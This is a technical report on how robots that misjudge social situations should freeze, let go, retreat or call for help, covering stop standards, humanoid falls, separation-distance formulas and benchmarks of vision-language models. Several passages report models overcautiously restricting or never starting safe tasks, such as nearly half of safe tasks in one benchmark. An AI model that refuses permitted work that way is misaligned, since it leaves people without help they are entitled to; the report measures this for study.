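# Safe default actions for robots that misread a social situation

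## What a default action is and when a robot needs one

A default action is what a robot does, without further deliberation, when it cannot tell which action is right. Factory machines have had such actions for decades, because a person may reach into the path of a moving arm at any moment. Robots that work in homes, hospitals and streets also need them for when they cannot tell what the people nearby are doing or feeling.

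Suppose a care robot is steadying an older person by the forearm, and the person cries out. The robot's grip may be hurting them, or they may be in danger from something else, such as a rug sliding underfoot. They may be shouting at someone who is attacking the robot. Or nobody may be in danger, and the person may have just remembered a pan on the stove.

The robot can't tell from the sound alone which of these explanations is true. If the grip hurts, the robot should loosen it, but if the person is slipping, loosening it would remove their only support. A robot that picks the wrong explanation has made a social misreading, which is a wrong judgment about what people are doing, feeling or intending, such as mistaking play for a fight.

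A robot can miss a real threat and keep squeezing a bruised arm. It can also take a default action when nobody is under threat, which is a false alarm. Designers usually can't reduce one error without increasing the other, because a trigger sensitive enough to detect every cry of pain will also respond to a good deal of laughter.

False alarms can do harm, as missed threats can, because a robot can distress people without injuring them. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, separate physical safety from perceived safety for this reason. They had 27 young adults play a quiz game with a robot and altered its behaviour to make the players uncomfortable, distrustful or less in control. Ratings of perceived safety moved together with ratings of comfort, control and trust. However, short bursts of unpredictable behaviour that left the robot's main function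 intact did not lower the ratings. One odd pause may therefore do little harm in a quiz game, but the experiment did not test people who were relying on a robot to stay upright.

### Four actions

A robot that freezes stops and stays still. A robot that releases stops pushing against, gripping or holding a person or object. A robot that retreats moves all or part of itself away from people. A robot that calls for help alerts or asks a remote operator, a bystander or an emergency service.

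Some of these actions can be combined, such as freezing and calling for help. Others conflict, such as freezing and letting go, because a robot that freezes while gripping someone's forearm keeps holding it. Choosing among them means considering both how likely each explanation of the cry is and how much harm each action would do if that explanation were true.

All four are attempts to reach a safe state, meaning one in which the robot poses an acceptably low risk in its current situation. The definition includes the situation because a motionless arm that is harmless in an empty room may be dangerous when someone's wrist is under it.

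*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, distinguishes a safe state from a minimal risk condition, which is the condition a vehicle's safety mechanism puts it in after certain events. The risk left over in that condition "may exceed the accepted risk threshold". For example, a car that loses its radio link may have no better option than to pull onto the shoulder of a motorway, where a lorry can still hit it. Similarly, if the frozen care robot's grip was causing the pain, the robot has completed its default action without reaching a safe state.

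### Kinds of stop

Machinery engineers have worked out freezing in more detail than the other three actions, and their terms are common throughout robotics. They distinguish an emergency stop, which a person triggers, typically by pressing a red button, from a protective stop, which the robot's own safety system triggers. The International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025) lists these as separate functions, along with a normal stop.

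Stops also differ in whether and when they cut electrical power. IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the machine coasts or brakes to an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on and the motors hold the machine's position.

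Universal Robots, a large maker of robot arms meant to work beside people, lists the category of each kind of stop in its *Safety FAQ*. The red button triggers a category 1 stop. A protective stop, which the company also calls a safeguard stop, is category 2, meaning the arm stands still under monitoring with its drives powered. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, it goes to category 1 or 0.

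The three stop categories describe how motion ends and what happens to the power afterwards, but none of them includes letting go. In the forearm case, a category 2 stop would leave the robot's hand where it was, with the motors on, so release has to be designed separately.

Universal Robots lists light curtains (rows of beams across an opening), laser scanners and safety controllers as the usual triggers for a stop, and its arms can also stop when a contact force passes a limit. These triggers all respond to a position, a force or a signal from another machine. If a person cried out in pain, such an arm would keep running until somebody pressed the stop button. Machinery safety therefore offers well-tested ways to stop a robot, but much less guidance on when to stop it because of what a person seems to feel. This gap limits how far the field's findings apply to robots that misread social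 situations.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

A category 0 stop rests on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless, which holds well enough for many robots. A humanoid study group at the engineering society IEEE (2025) explains why with the support polygon, the area that a robot's contact points mark out on the ground. A robot can stay balanced on its existing contacts as long as its centre of mass is above that area. For an ordinary four-wheeled robot, the polygon hardly changes and the centre of mass is always above it, so the robot stays standing when switched off.

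A two-legged robot changes its support polygon with every step and stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance. It is actively balanced, meaning it may fall when it loses power. ISO's draft safety standard for such robots includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, so a robot with wheels may also fall without power. Braking the joints and cutting power is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but IEEE warns that engineers must generally assume that a humanoid's locked pose is unstable.

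Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. Even when stopped, a humanoid has to keep balancing to be safe, which takes power, working sensors and working software. The group, at Siemens, built a work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes along a conveyor, then broke the radio link that carries the stop signal in four different ways, three times each. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that a humanoid can stop safely when the link breaks, but twelve trials with one robot in one small cell give little evidence of how often it would fail to.

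Their analysis also shows that stopping harder is not always safer, because an abrupt halt can disturb the robot more than its balance controller can correct. If the robot is told to stop while one foot is in the air, it generally has to put the foot down first. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and detection and signalling brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so they could cover nearly 1.8 metres before the robot is still. A factory can allow for this by mounting the curtain further away, but that doesn't help when the robot is already holding someone's arm.

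Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this balanced halt to a category 1 stop, but they could not verify whether the robot eventually cuts its power. If the power stays on to hold the stance, category 2 seems closer, though neither category fits well.

Sometimes a robot cannot stop upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping controller for the G1 in simulation and started it from 179,650 moments taken from recordings of human movement. It stopped the robot upright in 96.4% of them, but began to have trouble at around 2 to 3 metres per second. They added a check that estimates whether the stop will work before the robot commits to it. If the estimate is poor, the robot switches to a simple fall policy in which the joints only damp the motion, because they reasoned that forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled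 fall.

That check makes the same two errors. Its designers wanted most to avoid approving a stop that would fail, and they kept that error rare. The check approved 3.89% of the cases where a stop would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures describe the same set of starts, they imply that the check rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. Each of those rejections would have caused an unnecessary fall, possibly beside a person.

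A good final posture also depends on the task. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) bring their humanoid to rest with both feet planted and both arms raised alongside the body. That pose is sensible for a robot working alone, but a robot steadying someone by the forearm could not adopt it without letting go or pulling the person's arm along. Sun and colleagues state that safe behaviour depends on context, and they restrict their method to a known task and environment.

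An example scale from IEEE illustrates how far a default action could adapt to the robot's surroundings. At the lowest level, the robot cuts power to everything. Higher up, it applies brakes or curls up to cover its dangerous surfaces, regardless of what is around it. Above that, it observes its surroundings and plans a quick route to a safe state. At the top level, the robot always operates so that a power failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for instance by keeping a posture from which it would collapse away from them. The forearm case seems to need at least the planning level, since curling up around a person's arm would be worse than doing nothing.

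### Trigger, action, resumption

Every default action has three parts: what triggers it, what the robot does, and what must be true before the robot resumes. In the safety function that Ding and colleagues wrote for their humanoid cell, the robot comes to a balanced standstill when someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop. It stays there until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged a manual reset. Loss of the radio link triggers the same standstill.

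A robot can start its default action before anything goes wrong. The monitor that Sun and colleagues built continuously estimates the chance that a stop from the current posture would succeed. When that chance drops below a threshold, the monitor starts the stop while stopping is still possible. A robot that waits too long in an ambiguous situation may no longer be able to carry out its default action.

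Resumption gets the least attention of the three and is probably the hardest to carry over to social situations. Factory practice varies. Universal Robots, for example, allows its arms to resume from a protective stop either automatically or after a manual reset. Automatic resumption makes sense when the trigger was a person in a doorway, because a scanner can confirm that the doorway is empty. A sensor can't confirm in the same way that someone's distress has ended. An older person who falls silent after a cry may be comfortable again or may have fainted. This is a reason to make the robot wait for a clear answer from the person, or from someone who can see them, before resuming.

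The task may also have changed in the meantime. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, that a failure can leave a robot in a situation where its original plan can no longer continue. Someone who was halfway across a room when the robot froze may now be sitting on the floor, so resuming the walk from the next planned step would be another mistake.

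### Which machines

These questions arise for fixed arms, mobile and delivery robots, care robots and humanoids. Different safety standards cover them, depending on the machine's body and workplace. Care robots combine physical contact and social judgment most directly. The ISO (2014) standard for personal care robots covers servant robots that move around a home, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry one. It lists "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" as a source of hazards, which would include misreading a social situation along with every other kind of wrong decision.

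This report uses self-driving cars as examples where they provide the best-documented cases. They operate among strangers, they sometimes stop because their software cannot interpret a scene, and investigators have examined what happened next. Because a car cannot release a grip as a robot with a hand can, this evidence is mostly relevant to stopping, moving away and calling for help.

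## How robots judge whether someone is under threat, and how they get it wrong

A robot can stop for a frightened or injured person only if it detects that something is wrong. Software finds people in the robot's sensor data and estimates how they are moving. More software then turns these estimates into a judgment, such as that someone is falling or that two people are fighting. Later steps often can't correct an early error because they receive only the output of earlier steps, not the original sensor data.

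### Finding and tracking people

The robot first locates each person using camera images, often combined with distances from a depth camera or laser scanner. Many systems also produce a skeleton, a set of points marking the head, shoulders, elbows and other joints. Comparing skeletons from one frame to the next gives posture and speed. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, used a skeleton tracker with a Kinect depth camera to find where a person was touching a robot arm.

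Anything that hides part of the body can make this step fail. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's own reaching arm can block its camera's view. A care robot steadying someone by the forearm may cover the spot it is hurting. Small children are harder to find than adults, because they take up fewer pixels at the same distance and a chair can hide them completely. Poor visibility can also cause errors. Models that interpret images typically learn from clear, well-lit ones, according to *HorusEye* (2026), which introduces a test set of 15,244 images degraded with fog, smoke and thermal effects.

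Current systems can use a person's nearness as a trigger. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's model for directing robots halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. In *Tripwire* (2026), an AI agent running a robot arm writes its own monitoring program, which uses a model to check whether a person's hand or arm is close to the robot. Over 168 scenes, the arm touched the person in 32 with this system and in 86 without it. But 42% of the runs with a person ended without contact and with the task unfinished, compared with 27% of the runs without a person.

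Both systems mainly judge distance. Two children wrestling are equally far from the robot whether they are playing or fighting.

### Play, fights and cries

To tell play from fighting, software analyzes a few seconds of video or a sequence of skeletal poses and outputs a label, usually with a score. Most of this research is meant for surveillance cameras, so applying it to robots is an extrapolation. *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (2022) reports that recent methods reach about 98% accuracy on Hockey Fight, a set of 1,000 short clips of National Hockey League games in which half the clips show fights. The survey also says the set is not very challenging because its patterns of activity are simple. Hockey players mostly skate when they aren't fighting, but children may grab each other and fall over even in play.

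*Improving Video Violence Recognition with Human Interaction Learning* (2023) describes a network that sometimes mistook harmless physical contact for violence. Its developers collected examples of such contact from five datasets and found that their skeleton-based method distinguished them from real violence better than a conventional video method did. Body movement is therefore a useful clue, but a playful shove and an angry one can look much the same when reduced to skeletons.

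Distress is harder to detect than a punch. In their quiz-game experiment, Akalin and colleagues also recorded the players' faces and physiological signals. The physiological signals were better than facial expressions at predicting how safe the players felt, but a robot usually can't measure them unless the person wears a sensor. The players were uncomfortable at worst, so the experiment doesn't show how well either measure separates terror from excitement.

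Sound could help, because software can turn a microphone signal into words, such as "stop" or "let go", or into a label, such as "scream", though even a correct label doesn't show why someone screamed. The software can fail when the robot's motors are noisy, a television is on, several people talk at once or someone speaks a language it doesn't know.

### What a push means

Touch gives a robot evidence that a camera may miss. A robot can detect a contact from the torques in its joints, then try to classify it. Lippi and colleagues built a system that separates deliberate contacts from accidental ones.

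The system first subtracts the forces that the task should produce, such as the pressure of a sponge on a table. A recurrent neural network, which takes earlier readings into account, then receives the size of the remaining torque 50 times a second and detects whether a person is touching the arm. If so, the system uses the contact point from the camera to calculate the force the person is applying. A second network labels the contact deliberate or accidental based on how strong that force is and how it builds up and fades. It does not use the force's direction.

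The second network labelled 89.3% of readings correctly for the person who had supplied its training data, but only 81.6% for four new people. It was weakest on accidental contacts, recognising either 66% or 73% of those readings for the new people, depending on how one reads the paper's error table. Some of these errors are delays, because the network needs several readings to classify a contact.

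A wrong label can produce the wrong movement. If the system judges a push on the robot's hand deliberate, the arm lets the person guide it. If it judges a contact accidental, the arm moves away until it is at least about 40 centimetres from the person. Neither label describes what the person feels. Someone wrenching their wrist free in fear and someone teaching the robot a movement both make deliberate contact.

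Other classifiers sort contacts by their physical form. Mohammad, Muscheid and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, separate collisions from clamping, in which the robot traps part of someone's body. They warn that if the robot misclassifies a contact, its reaction can make the contact more dangerous. Their robot pulls back after a collision and opens the trapping joint after clamping. If the classifier is too uncertain, the robot only supports its own weight, so a person can push it away. *SafePR* (2025) reports 84% accuracy for a clamping classifier tested in different arm positions.

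*Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) also addresses how to distinguish contact with a person, a soft object and a hard object. Weak contacts are a problem for all these methods because they are easy to confuse with ordinary variation in the motor signals. *CoPRE* (2026), which deals with cheap robot arms, counts a contact only after several readings in a row reach a threshold. This should reduce false alarms, but it also delays detection, and a small child may not push hard enough to reach the threshold.

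### Asking a model what is going on

A vision-language model takes in images and a question, then answers in words. It may be able to use context that a force sensor or skeleton tracker lacks, such as a judo mat under two people grappling. Context can also mislead the model. If it has seen few pictures of festivals with bonfires, it may mistake one for an emergency.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test such models on physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that the best result on the first version, 84.3% agreement with the desired behaviour, came from giving a model written rules of conduct generated from data. For the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues turned hospital injury reports into 319 written scenarios and used similar reports to generate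 287 short videos. Five people labelled each item, and the team removed items on which the labellers disagreed too much.

Jindal and colleagues asked the three leading models of September 2025 to pick the most likely injury in a scenario from four options. The models were right in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Accuracy on the videos was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by less. The models could usually identify a danger described in text, such as that a toddler with a pill in its mouth may be poisoned, but were worse at recognising danger on video. The researchers also asked for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which could be too much when someone is falling.

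These scores don't measure how often a model raises a false alarm. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested this with 100 pairs of synthetic images. Each pair shows an emergency and a safe scene that resembles it, such as someone resuscitating a person and someone practising on a mannequin. The 17 models recognised 70–100% of the emergencies but also called 31–96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 got the same seven safe scenes wrong. A smaller test of four models on real photographs showed the same pattern. When the researchers told four models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies.

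Newer models still have this problem. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. To score, a model had to choose the right type of response, such as going ahead, asking a question, adding precautions or handing over to a person, as well as identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. On single images, it wrongly went ahead in only 4.6% of the cases that needed an intervention, but it restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks.

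Cui and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, extra training on 40,000 safety examples. On image sequences, the share of needed interventions the model missed fell from 75% to zero, but the share of safe tasks it restricted rose from 10.5% to 71.9%.

A robot also has to react at the right moment. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 harmless ones, without letting them see ahead. A model's first warning counted as correct only if it came after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident, and identified the right cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 20.0%, although it gave some warning before the accident in 93.6% of the videos. Models that gave more correct warnings also tended to raise more false alarms.

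Results varied greatly with the setting. In daily-life videos, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56.2% of cases and raised false alarms in 22.7% of harmless videos. In driving videos, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers at home tend to look unusual, like open flames, while the moments before a crash look like ordinary traffic. If so, telling play from fighting may be more like the driving task, because play and fighting look similar.

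The models were also slow to answer. The test gave them unlimited time, and their well-timed first warnings came a median of 1.7 seconds before the accident. In May 2026, the fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds per answer, so many of those warnings would have come too late in real life.

Better vision alone probably won't fix these errors. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines 263 cases in which a model wrongly judged that a construction worker was at risk of being struck. In 58.6% of them, the model's internal signals correctly placed the worker far from the hazard, but it still reported a risk. Similarly, a model might detect that two children are smiling and still report a fight because one has the other in a headlock.

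A model can miss danger more often than it raises false alarms. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The models correctly perceived both images in 48 to 51 pairs but correctly judged the safety of both in only 15 to 28. One model, InternVL3, judged 39 unsafe images safe and only 8 safe images unsafe. Designers therefore can't assume an untested model will err on the side of caution.

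Caution can also prevent a robot from doing its job near people. In *LEASH* (2026), four leading models controlled a real robot arm that had to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife. None completed either task safely, and in many trials the robot never began the movement. Two of the models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so simulations may not predict how a robot will behave around real people.

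All of these tests concern physical hazards, and none measures whether a model can tell distress from excitement. Choi and colleagues used still images, and Zhao and colleagues excluded accidents that a viewer could have foreseen only by hearing something. Neither test therefore covers a cry of pain from someone holding a robot's arm.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google DeepMind test that measures, among other things, whether a model asks for human help when it is unsure. Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. This seems to rule out relying on them to decide when a care robot should loosen its grip.

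### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose that 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a real threat, and that a detector catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless encounters. These figures are only illustrative. In 10,000 encounters, the detector will raise 0.95 correct alarms on average, and 1% of the other 9,999 encounters will produce about 100 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is right is therefore:

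0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094, or about 1 in 106.

A robot with 200 encounters a day would raise about two false alarms daily and meet a real threat about once every 50 days. At the 22.7% false-alarm rate Claude Opus 4.7 had on daily-life videos, even a detector that caught every threat would be right only about once in 2,270 alarms.

If the robot takes the same default action at every alarm, the harm it prevents in one real threat has to outweigh the harm it does in about 105 false alarms. A one-second pause could easily pass that test if nobody is relying on the robot's movement. Letting go of someone who is leaning on the robot probably wouldn't, because a few of those 105 people might fall. If the robot calls the emergency services, the false alarms also cost money. Choi and colleagues put the immediate cost of a false fire alarm at $1,000 to $2,500, so 105 of them would cost roughly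 $105,000 to $260,000 for each real emergency. People may also stop taking the alarms seriously.

The robot could instead respond to the first alarm with a mild action, such as slowing down, and save more disruptive actions for when a second check agrees. If the second check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, an alarm from both would be right about 47% of the time. However, requiring both to agree would miss nearly 10% of threats, compared with 5% for one detector. Independence is also hard to achieve, since all 17 models misjudged the same seven safe scenes. Using a force sensor or asking the person would probably help more than running a second model on the same picture.

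The result also depends on where the robot works. If 1 encounter in 100 involved a real threat, as might happen on a ward where patients often fall, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A more disruptive default action could then be reasonable. Designers therefore need to estimate how common threats are in a particular place before setting the detector's threshold. Benchmarks that contain as many emergencies as safe scenes can't provide that estimate.

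### The robot at the Tianjin festival

On 9 February 2025, a humanoid robot lunged towards spectators at a Spring Festival event in Tianjin, China. Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival* reports that it was one of several Unitree H1 robots there and that a spectator had just held out a hand for a handshake. Asia Business Daily's *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward*, which cites Reuters among its sources, describes the robot thrusting its head towards the visitor. Security staff pulled the robot back. No injuries were reported in Tianjin, but robots have kicked children at other shows.

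The video and press reports agree on this sequence of events, but they don't establish its cause. The Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) reports that the organisers called it a "simple robot failure", which doesn't identify what failed, and said that the robot had passed earlier safety tests. An AI-generated summary in *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to "a programming or sensor error", which would cover most of the possible causes.

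Other explanations are guesses. According to HackSignal's *AI Robot's Unexpected Movement at Festival Raises Safety Concerns*, unnamed technical experts suggested that the robot lost its balance and was trying to correct itself. This is plausible for an actively balanced robot, but the site is a weak source. The Express Tribune's *AI robot attacks' participant at Chinese festival* (2025) reports that some people online called the movement an attack, while others called it a malfunction. These accounts contain no evidence that the robot meant to hurt anyone.

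The footage can't show whether the robot's software registered the outstretched hand and responded to it, so the timing alone doesn't establish that the robot misread the gesture. Better perception might have prevented the lunge if the robot did misread the hand, but if it lost its balance just as someone happened to reach out, a wider gap between the robot and the crowd would have done more good.

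## When a robot should stop and stay still

The gap a robot needs depends on how far it and the nearest person can travel before the robot stops. A freeze happens in stages. Something triggers it, the robot's electronics react, the motors brake, the robot holds still, and eventually a person or software lets it resume.

### From trigger to standstill

Ding and colleagues give a time for each stage of a stop in their humanoid work cell. The light curtain detects a person within 11 milliseconds. The signal then takes 4 to 10 milliseconds to pass through an input module, 15 to 40 to pass through the safety controller, 30 to 39 to cross the radio link under normal conditions, and 5 to 20 to register on the robot. These steps take at most 120 milliseconds in total, roughly a tenth of the 1.1-second worst case, and braking takes the rest. If a radio message is late, the system waits up to 192 milliseconds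 before stopping the robot anyway, which would raise the worst case to nearly 1.3 seconds.

A robot that had to judge whether someone was frightened before it could stop would react far more slowly than a light curtain, which only has to detect that something broke a beam. The fastest vision-language model that Zhao and colleagues timed took a median of 3.5 seconds to answer, long enough for an adult to walk 5.6 metres. This delay suggests that a simple distance or force sensor should trigger the freeze, and that the robot should use the slower model to interpret the situation once it is still.

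A robot that has stopped can either keep its power on or cut it. According to Gao and colleagues, IEC 60204-1 generally requires an emergency stop to end with the power off (category 0 or 1), but allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill. Those exceptions matter near people because cutting power can release a load or make a robot unstable. For example, a robot that stops while lifting an older person out of a chair should keep its power on.

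Gao and colleagues distinguish between removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions in which the task can succeed, and resuming the task. Freezing achieves the first at best. Ding and colleagues point out that stopping while handling an object may leave the object in an uncertain state. In a factory that might mean a misplaced cube, but in a kitchen it could mean a pan of hot water tilted over the edge of the hob.

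### The protective separation distance

Engineers use a formula to work out how close a person can come to a moving robot before it must begin to stop. The result is the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the version in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It adds up:

- how far the person travels before the robot is still
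- how far the robot travels while it is reacting
- how far the robot travels while it is braking
- how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
- the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, moved the formula into a normative annex, which makes it part of the standard's requirements. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) assumes, the formula becomes:

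S = h × (r + v/a) + v × r + v²/2a + C

Here h is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, r is the robot's reaction time, a is its braking rate and C allows for reach and measurement error. The first term is usually the largest, because the person keeps moving the whole time the robot is reacting and braking.

In this illustrative example, a wheeled care robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows by 1 metre per second for every second of braking. It takes 0.8 seconds to stop, including 0.5 seconds of braking. The allowances total 0.2 metres. The specification assumes that an adult walks at 1.6 metres per second but gives no separate speed for a child, so the second column below uses 3 metres per second, which many schoolchildren can exceed.

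| | Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during the stop | 1.28 m | 2.40 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| Reach and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.76 m | 2.88 m |

Suppose the designers set the robot up for adults, and a child runs straight at it. The robot would begin to stop when the child was 1.76 metres away. Even if its sensors were perfect, the child would reach it about half a second later, while it was still moving at about 0.3 metres per second. Most of the force of the collision would come from the child's own speed. If the robot began to stop when the child was 2.88 metres away, it would be stationary by the time the child reached it, but the child could still run into it.

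Designers can also rearrange the formula to find the highest speed the robot may have when someone is a given distance away:

v = √(h² + a²r² + 2a(S − C)) − ar − h

The care robot may move at up to 0.5 metres per second when a walking adult is 1.76 metres away. If the person might be a running child, the limit drops to 0.19 metres per second, and within 1.1 metres the robot must already be still. In a nursery, this rule would keep the robot stopped for much of the day, similar to how some navigation planners freeze among pedestrians. Cutting the robot's reaction time from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds would shorten the distance it must keep from the child by 0.7 metres.

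Published distances vary widely depending on what they include. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for the UR3, a small arm, moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres per second. That figure leaves out the person's reach and the error in locating them, and its reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers only the robot's control loop. It also assumes that the arm stops within 50 millimetres in a tenth of a second. Steady braking from that speed over that time would take 250 millimetres, raising the total to 0.436 metres.

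A humanoid needs more room. In 1.1 seconds, Ding and colleagues' worst case, a child running at 3 metres per second would cover 3.3 metres, more than the length of their 3-metre work cell. The humanoid may also be walking towards the child when the stop begins, which would close the gap faster.

Rules based on distance don't help once the robot is touching someone. ISO/TS 15066 has other rules for that case, which allow contact but limit its force and pressure. A robot holding a person's forearm would need limits like these.

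### When cutting power drops the robot

An actively balanced robot that loses power may fall on someone. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the IEEE study group's report, gives the average height of current humanoids as 163 centimetres and the average weight as 66 kilograms. Nearly all have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. The study group warns that a humanoid that fails completely will probably topple or crumple onto whatever is below it, and could trap a pet, a small child or an older person.

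An average humanoid releases about 530 joules when it falls, assuming its centre of mass is at half its height. A 5-kilogram weight would have to drop nearly 11 metres to release as much. The floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of the energy, but a small child underneath could still absorb much of it.

People near a falling humanoid robot would have little time to move out of the way. A full-sized humanoid takes about 800 to 900 milliseconds to fall from a standing position after a mild push, according to Goswami, Yun and colleagues in *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots*. An adult who started walking away the instant the fall began would cover at most 1.44 metres, less than the robot's height. Someone leaning on the robot would probably fall with it.

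Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* recommends that humanoids slow down, reroute or pause in proportion to the risk, rather than cut power automatically. Nathan Bivans, who wrote it, is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems. Graded responses also depend on the robot reading the situation correctly, so they are harder to trust when people are involved.

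### Stopping upright or sitting down

A controlled stop with the power on is the best outcome for people nearby, if it works. Sun and colleagues count a stop as successful if the robot reaches its resting pose within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it should avoid or exceeding a joint's range. To train their monitor, they start a simulated robot from moments in a real robot's records and see how each stop turns out. Setting the monitor's threshold higher makes the robot stop earlier but also interrupts it more often.

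Real robots may do worse than simulated ones. Long and colleagues tried to stop a real G1 30 times during each of five movements. Stopping failed one to three times (3–10%) in each of the three easiest movements and 28 times in the hardest. In simulation, stops during low-difficulty movements failed in only 9 of 510 trials. The real robot's failure rates are rough because the group did not record its pose and inferred failures from the readings of their own estimators. Even a 3% chance of falling would be hard to accept in a robot that stops several times a day beside frail people.

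The estimators also ignore the robot's arms. Long and colleagues found that leaving out the arm joints improved predictions for unfamiliar movements, which makes sense for a robot whose arms are free. But if an older person were hanging on to one arm, the estimators might detect the load only after it had tilted the robot's body or shifted its legs. The tests did not include a robot holding a person, so they can't show whether a stop that works for a robot alone would also work for the robot and the person together.

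A robot with a few seconds to spare could crouch or sit before cutting its power. Halving the height of its centre of mass would roughly halve the energy of a later fall, and a seated robot would have little further to drop. This reasoning comes from mechanics rather than from trials beside people. Sitting down takes time and clear floor space, and the bending legs could trap someone standing close. Crouching or sitting would therefore suit a robot with a failing battery better than one that has just detected a scream from someone within arm's reach.

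### Choosing how to fall

A robot that can't stay upright may still be able to choose where it lands. A toppling humanoid pivots over one edge of its support polygon, so moving a foot changes that edge and with it the direction of the fall. Goswami and colleagues built a controller that scores each possible direction according to where people and objects are, then works out where the robot should step. It can also move the robot's joints to shift its mass and change the direction of the fall further.

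The group tested this on a NAO, a humanoid small enough to stand on a table. They divided the semicircle in front of it into four equal sectors, put dolls in three of them and pushed the robot from behind. Over four trials they moved the empty sector, and the robot fell into it each time. The push was always the same and the dolls stayed still, whereas a frightened child might run in any direction, including into the empty sector. The method also needs working motors, so it fails once the power is off.

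More recent work trains neural networks to fall, mostly to protect the robot. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated 81,920 runs in which a walking humanoid faced pushes, slips, trips, noisy sensors, delays or errors in its model of its own body. One network learned from these runs to recognise when a fall was unavoidable, and a second network then took over and controlled the fall. Compared with unprotected falls, the system reduced peak contact forces on a G1 by 68.3% and eliminated 99.3% of collisions involving fragile parts.

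Meng and colleagues trained their robot to limit damage to itself, though a softer landing could also do less harm to a person underneath. Their scoring system gave impacts on the head and hands a weight of 1,000, impacts on the shins and shoulders a weight of 1, and impacts on the torso, thighs and elbows a weight of 0.5, so the robot learned to land on its sturdiest parts. These weights reflect what each part costs to replace and how much the robot needs it, and there is no penalty for hitting a bystander. The robot also rolls to spread the impact over a longer time, which takes up more floor space.

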